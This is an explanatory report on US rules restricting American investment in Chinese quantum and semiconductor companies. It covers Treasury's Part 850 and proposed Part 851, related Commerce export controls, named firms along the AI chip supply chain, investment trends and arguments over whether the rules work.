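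The rule has no such test for quantum computers, probably because the same machine can run many different programs. A company may build one to study chemical reactions, but a buyer could use a sufficiently powerful version to break codes by changing only the software. A sensor's purpose is usually easier to see from its design, although a gravity sensor that finds ore can also find tunnels.

The end-use test fits poorly with the U.S. Treasury Department's warning that the Chinese government can compel private companies to share technology with its military and intelligence services. If it can, a sensor company's peaceful intentions offer limited protection. The test still spares ordinary medical and mining businesses, but investors have to judge intentions using only evidence such as customer lists, research grants and marketing.

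### Quantum networks

A quantum network sends quantum states between distant devices, usually as single particles of light. It could join several small quantum computers into a more powerful one. It can also support quantum key distribution, in which two parties use particles of light to create a secret encryption key. Measuring the particles disturbs them, so the two parties can detect an eavesdropper.

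Part 850 prohibits investment in a company that develops or produces a quantum network or communication system for any of three purposes:

- linking quantum computers to increase their power;
- secure communication, such as quantum key distribution;
- any other military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

The customer matters only for the last of these purposes. The rule prohibits investment in a company that sells quantum key distribution, whether it sells to banks or to the army. A network for some other civilian purpose, such as comparing the clocks of two observatories, would be outside the rule.

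The ban on secure communication has a different rationale from the ban on quantum computers. Quantum key distribution could make Chinese messages harder for American intelligence agencies to read, but it does not help China read American messages.

### Classifying Origin Quantum

Origin Quantum is a Hefei company that grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China. In January 2024 it launched Wukong, a 72-qubit superconducting computer. It also makes its own qubit chips and has developed dilution refrigerators. Building the computer is enough to bring Origin under the rule's ban on US investment, and its work on the chips and refrigerators seems to be enough as well.

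A 72-qubit machine meets the qubit threshold in Commerce's export rules only if its error rate is 0.01 percent or less. Wukong's published error rate for two-qubit operations is a few percent, so an equivalent American machine would fall below the threshold. An American investor, however, may not buy a private stake in Origin.

Commerce added Origin to its Entity List in May 2024. The listing restricts exports to the company but does not change its classification under Part 850, because Origin already falls in the prohibited category.

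The rule treats private stakes and publicly traded shares differently. Americans may not buy a private stake in Origin, which began preparing for a Shanghai stock market listing in 2025. If it lists, the exception for publicly traded securities would generally allow them to buy its shares on the exchange. QuantumCTek, a Hefei company that makes equipment for quantum key distribution, is already listed in Shanghai. Americans may generally buy its shares, but may not form a joint venture with it to make the same equipment.

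### The comments and Treasury's response

The U.S. Treasury Department received 60 letters on its 2023 notice and more than 40 on its June 2024 draft rule. Commenters on the notice wanted clearer definitions, consistency with other government programmes where possible, and a narrowly targeted rule that would not harm American competitiveness. Treasury replied that detailed definitions would limit unintended effects, but that it also wanted to avoid loopholes.

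Treasury dealt with that conflict when it drafted the sensor provision. Its 2023 notice proposed to cover only sensors designed "exclusively" for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. A company could have avoided the ban by selling a few units to hospitals. The 2024 draft removed "exclusively", which made the ban broader and harder to evade.

The rule only partly matches other programmes. Its supercomputer limit follows Commerce's figures, but its quantum computer ban does not. Comments on the draft closed on 4 August 2024, a month before Commerce published its qubit thresholds, so commenters could not ask Treasury to copy the published version. Treasury issued its final rule about seven weeks after Commerce published the thresholds, and kept the ban without one.

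### What Part 851 would change

Part 850 treats supercomputers as part of the semiconductor sector. The COINS Act makes "high-performance computing and supercomputing" a separate sector, and *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* confirms that Treasury's proposed rule would do the same. Pillsbury compared the Act with the current rules and found it unclear what, if anything, "high-performance computing" adds to their scope.

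Rhodium Group identifies one addition, a notice requirement for high-performance computing interconnects, the fast links and switches that let thousands of processors work on one problem. Part 850 may not cover a Chinese company that makes them if it buys its chips from others and does not build whole supercomputers. Under the proposed Part 851, investment in that company would require notice. The proposal also bans investment in optical components for these links, so investment in a company that makes both could be prohibited.

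The supercomputer limit may also matter less in practice, because many companies that install large clusters use them to develop AI. WilmerHale reports that Part 851 would prohibit investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. Investment in a Chinese company of this kind would therefore be prohibited regardless of how many petaflops its cluster delivers.

In the table below, the last column follows Rhodium Group's summary of the biggest changes, and a dash means that the summary lists none.

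| Company's activity | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Develops, installs, sells or produces supercomputers at or above the limit | Prohibited | – |
| Builds only computers below the limit | Outside | – |
| Makes high-performance computing interconnects from bought-in chips | Outside | Notifiable |
| Develops quantum computers of any size | Prohibited | – |
| Produces dilution refrigerators or two-stage pulse tube cryocoolers | Prohibited | – |
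| Designs or fabricates circuits for 4.5 kelvin or below | Prohibited | – |
| Makes quantum sensors for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | – |
| Makes quantum sensors only for other uses | Outside | – |
| Makes quantum key distribution systems | Prohibited | – |

The Act would let Treasury require notice of some quantum technology transactions. According to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs*, the Treasury secretary may set parameters for both prohibited and notifiable transactions in each of the Act's five sectors, including quantum. The main changes that WilmerHale and Wiley describe do not include a quantum notice requirement.

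Such a group could cover civilian sensors, which Treasury currently receives no notices about. It could also include small quantum computers if Treasury adopted a qubit threshold, but investment in Origin would stay prohibited because the company is on the Entity List.

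## Following the rule along the AI chip supply chain

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require. Cambricon, a Beijing company founded by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, designs one called the Siyuan 590. At least seven other kinds of company help turn a design like this into a working data centre. Chinese chip firms rarely disclose their suppliers, so some of the companies below are included as leading Chinese firms at their step in the supply chain and may not work on this chip.

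Cambricon's engineers need EDA software to lay out the circuit. Many Chinese designers use American programs, and the best-known Chinese alternative comes from Empyrean, also in Beijing. SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's largest contract chip maker and can fabricate the processor, using etching and deposition machines from suppliers such as NAURA. CXMT, in Hefei, makes the memory, and Tongfu Microelectronics packages chips. Innolight makes optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the fibres between servers. Sugon assembles the finished processors into clusters.

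The table gives the result for a private stake, a joint venture or a new plant. The Part 851 column is based on Rhodium Group's account of the proposal.

| Step | Company | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Empyrean | Prohibited | Prohibited | Shenzhen |
| Equipment | NAURA | Prohibited | Prohibited | Shenzhen |
| Chip design | Cambricon | Prohibited | Prohibited | Shanghai |
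| Fabrication | SMIC | Prohibited | Prohibited | Shanghai and Hong Kong |
| Memory | CXMT | Prohibited | Prohibited | Applied in Shanghai, December 2025 |
| Packaging | Tongfu | Prohibited | Prohibited | Shenzhen |
| Optical parts | Innolight | Probably notifiable | Prohibited | Shenzhen |
| Cluster building | Sugon | Prohibited | Prohibited | Shanghai |

The rule prohibits notifiable deals with companies on the Entity List, which has included Cambricon since December 2022 and NAURA since December 2024. An investor therefore could not avoid the prohibition by arguing that Cambricon's Siyuan 590 falls short of the performance limit for designs, or that NAURA's older machines belong in the proposed notice category for mature-node equipment.

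Only Innolight's result changes. It designs photonic chips for its transceivers, and if those count as integrated circuits, an investment is notifiable today. A rival that bought all its chips and only assembled modules might be outside the rule, unless the assembly counted as packaging. Part 851 would remove most of this doubt by prohibiting investment in makers of photonic circuits and optical components. The change would affect a large industry. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts China's share of the global transceiver market at 56 percent. The import ban, which the Federal Communications Commission proposed in August 2026, would restrict the same companies' sales to the United States.

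The US chip designer AMD sold a majority stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou and Penang to Tongfu in 2016 and kept 15 percent. The rule does not require AMD to sell that stake, which predates the rule. But if AMD put new equity into the Suzhou plant and the plant did advanced packaging, the rule would probably prohibit the new investment. The exception for a parent company financing its subsidiary would not apply because AMD does not control the plant.

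### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of DRAM chips stacked on a base chip, and making it takes two kinds of work that Part 850 already bans.

The rule applies to both fabricating the DRAM and stacking it. In January 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights measured a feature size of 16 nanometres in CXMT's newest memory, which puts CXMT inside the ban on advanced DRAM. Stacking counts as advanced packaging however old the chips are.

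Companies often split the work, but each ban applies independently. Reuters reported in May 2024 that CXMT had developed samples of HBM with Tongfu. The rule prohibits US investment in CXMT because of its DRAM, even if CXMT never stacks a chip, and in Tongfu because it stacks chips, even though it makes no DRAM. Manufacturers made some early HBM from DRAM too coarse to meet the fabrication test, but a Chinese company that did the same would still need someone to stack the chips, and the stacking ban would apply. The newest generation of HBM may add a third route to prohibition, because some manufacturers order its base chips from factories that use advanced logic processes.

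So Rhodium Group's description of HBM as a new prohibition in Part 851 overstates the change a little. The proposal could still matter for companies that design HBM but have others make and stack it, and for companies that make older DRAM for stacks but send the chips elsewhere for assembly. Investments in either are normally notifiable today, and a ban that named HBM could prohibit them, depending on which activities the final text lists.

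### Money and goods

Treasury's rule restricts American money and the expertise that comes with it, while Commerce's export controls restrict goods, software and technology. An American company that sells a vacuum pump to the Chinese toolmaker NAURA has to check the export controls. If it buys a tenth of a private Chinese company that makes etching machines, it has to check the investment rule. If it contributes both cash and machine designs to a joint venture, it has to satisfy both.

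Export controls also cover some expertise. Since October 2022, Commerce has restricted the help Americans can give advanced Chinese chip factories, even when no American product is involved.

Commerce's rules also reach further abroad than Treasury's. Commerce can restrict a machine made in another country if the machine depends on American technology, and it has used this power to stop foreign companies from supplying Chinese chip makers. Treasury has no equivalent power over foreign investment, so a Dutch pension fund or a Gulf state's investment fund can buy stakes that an American cannot.

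### Commerce's November 2026 rule

Chinese AI companies can use American chips without importing them by renting them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed that view in 2014.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this opening. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing power is significant if its total TPP exceeds 12 million. A medium-sized cluster of 2,404 Nvidia A100s, or 758 of the later H100s, is enough.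 Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together if they share work as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one customer's cluster between two buildings. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Commerce also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing gaps that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

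The part on chip design concerns foreign factories. A contract manufacturer or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless Commerce has approved or authorised the designer, or the company can show that the chip isn't restricted. The new rule leaves fewer ways to show this, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. A firm like Cambricon will therefore find it harder to use a factory outside China and will depend more on SMIC.

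These changes do not seem to affect the Commerce provisions that the investment rule uses. Morrison Foerster lists no changes to the performance figures in ECCN 3A090.a. Commerce deleted its entry for AI model weights, but Part 850 does not use that entry. The new data-centre control does not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

The rule shows how the two programmes fit together. An American can invest in a Malaysian-owned data centre that rents chips to Chinese customers, because Part 850 normally covers neither the owner nor the activity, but the data centre may now need a licence to get the chips.

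### American investment before and after 2023

Public figures on American investment in Chinese chip companies are incomplete. Rhodium Group produced the best early count for *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021. Rhodium found 58 deals in China's chip industry between 2017 and 2020 with American venture firms, chip companies or other private investors among the participants, more than twice as many as in the previous four years. One was Intel's investment in Primarius, a Chinese maker of EDA software. Part 850 would prohibit that investment today if Primarius were still private. The count includes every deal with an American participant, so it does not show how much of the money was American.

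Later figures cover all technology. Reuters, using data from the research firm PitchBook, reported in August 2023 that US venture investment in China had dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. So far in 2023, American venture investors had put $1.2 billion into Chinese technology start-ups.

Most of this fall came before Biden signed his executive order, and all of it before the ban took effect, so the ban cannot have directly caused it. Investors may have anticipated restrictions, but they had other reasons to leave. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies began in late 2020, China's economy slowed, and Chinese chip firms increasingly preferred domestic investors, who posed no political risk.

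Reorganisations also make investment figures harder to interpret. In 2023 the Silicon Valley firm Sequoia announced it would separate from its Chinese arm, which became HongShan. A database that sorts investors by headquarters will count HongShan's deals as Chinese, even if American universities and pension funds still supply some of its money.

Treasury's count of about 100 notifications since January 2025 does not separate chips from AI or give amounts. A fair test of the rule would compare how the number and size of chip deals changed after it took effect with how they changed for investors from countries without such a rule. The available figures do not allow that comparison.

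### China's own money

China's government has much more to spend on chips than American venture investors ever put in. It invests mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The first fund, set up in 2014, had about 139 billion yuan, and the second, in 2019, had about 204 billion. The third, registered in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and six state-owned banks supply about a third of the capital.

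Shareholders have promised the $47.5 billion, and the fund will invest it over several years. Spread evenly over five years, it would be about $9.5 billion a year, close to PitchBook's figure for American venture investment in all of China in 2022. Chip companies received only part of that American money, and Chinese local governments and state banks also finance them, so the gap between Chinese state funding and American venture investment in chips is wider than the difference between these two figures.

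### Buying the listed companies

Chinese chip makers have also raised large sums from the stock market. Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of AI processors, listed in Shanghai on 5 December 2025 after raising 8 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion). Its shares closed the first day at more than five times the offer price. MetaX, a Shanghai rival, listed on 17 December and rose even more on its first day. Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. CXMT applied in December 2025 to raise 29.5 billion yuan in Shanghai.

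Private stakes in all four companies would be prohibited, yet Americans may generally buy their shares once they trade on an exchange. Treasury widened this exception slightly on 23 December 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) sets out the main points:

- An investor may buy new shares that a listed company issues in a follow-on offering, if they are interchangeable with the shares already trading.
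- An investor may buy a bond or other instrument that converts into listed shares. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) notes that the instrument itself need not be listed.
- An investor may agree before a company's flotation to buy shares, provided the shares are publicly traded when the investor acquires them.
- An investor may hold the right to nominate a director, but not to appoint one. Earlier guidance had in effect capped some holdings at 3 percent where local law gave larger shareholders this right.

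Companies listing in Shanghai usually allot shares several days before trading starts, so an American who takes part in the offering may acquire them too early to meet the timing condition. Buying on the exchange once trading starts avoids the problem.

The first point is the hardest to reconcile with the rule's purpose. When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to whoever sold them. In a follow-on offering, it goes to the company, which can spend it on engineers or machines. An American fund can then directly finance a chip designer that it could not have backed a year earlier, though Treasury can reply that the fund still supplies only cash.

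Other laws close part of this gap. SMIC is on Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, and a separate order forbids Americans to buy those companies' publicly traded shares. The COINS Act also lets the president stop Americans from buying significant amounts of shares or debt in Chinese companies with substantial defence or surveillance work. It directs the president to consider adding companies to the military-industrial list, including those already on the Entity List. Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren are all on the Entity List, so Americans could eventually be barred from buying their shares too.

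Part 851 would keep the general exception. The proposal excludes stock purchases and many other financial investments, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

### Arguments about whether it works

Critics point out that China does not lack capital. The Big Fund and the Moore Threads listing support their point, and losing American investors would barely affect a company such as SMIC. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can". He may be right, but that does not show that American capital adds much to what China already has.

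The better reply is that investors can bring more than money. Lip-Bu Tan, now Intel's chief executive, ran a San Francisco venture firm that invested early in SMIC, and he sat on SMIC's board until 2018. A director with his contacts could help a young chip maker in ways that a state bank could not. China's state funds also have a mixed record of choosing companies, and Chinese investigators detained several Big Fund executives in 2022 in a corruption inquiry. The argument is most convincing for start-ups and weakest for the large listed firms in the table, which have experienced managers and plenty of customers.

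A second objection is that investors from allied countries can take the Americans' place. The Congressional Research Service reports that some US business groups support a targeted programme but worry about foreign firms filling the gap. Non-American investors have already put money into neighbouring industries, as when a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, in 2024.

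In response, the United States is trying to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules, as the COINS Act directs. Progress has been slow. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, with final reports due in June 2026. Cleary Gottlieb describes this as a recommendation, and a review does not stop any deal. Taiwan, whose chip expertise matters more to China than Europe's, has long required approval for investment on the mainland. Rhodium Group expects the United States to press its partners through trade agreements. Until more of them agree, the rule probably affects who invests in some Chinese companies more than how much money those companies receive.

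The third complaint is that the rule discourages legal deals. An investor has to investigate a target's technology and owners and check whether it appears on several lists, and may decide that a small stake in a maker of simple chips is not worth the legal fees. SIA (2024), the US chip industry association, asked Treasury for a "narrowly tailored" rule for similar reasons.

The COINS Act will ease the rule somewhat by letting investors ask Treasury confidentially for its non-binding view of a deal. It will also let them buy out a covered Chinese company's whole stake in a business outside the countries of concern, which removes Chinese ownership instead of financing it. The proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000, according to ABC News. That would help individuals and employees with very small stakes, but Amidi would still have had to file a notice.

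The notice category is meant to let less dangerous investments go ahead while Treasury learns about them. If investors avoid Chinese chips altogether, Treasury will receive fewer notices and know less about the industry. Some supporters may see the lost deals as a benefit, since these investors cannot fund the wrong company by mistake, but that view is hard to reconcile with having a notice category.
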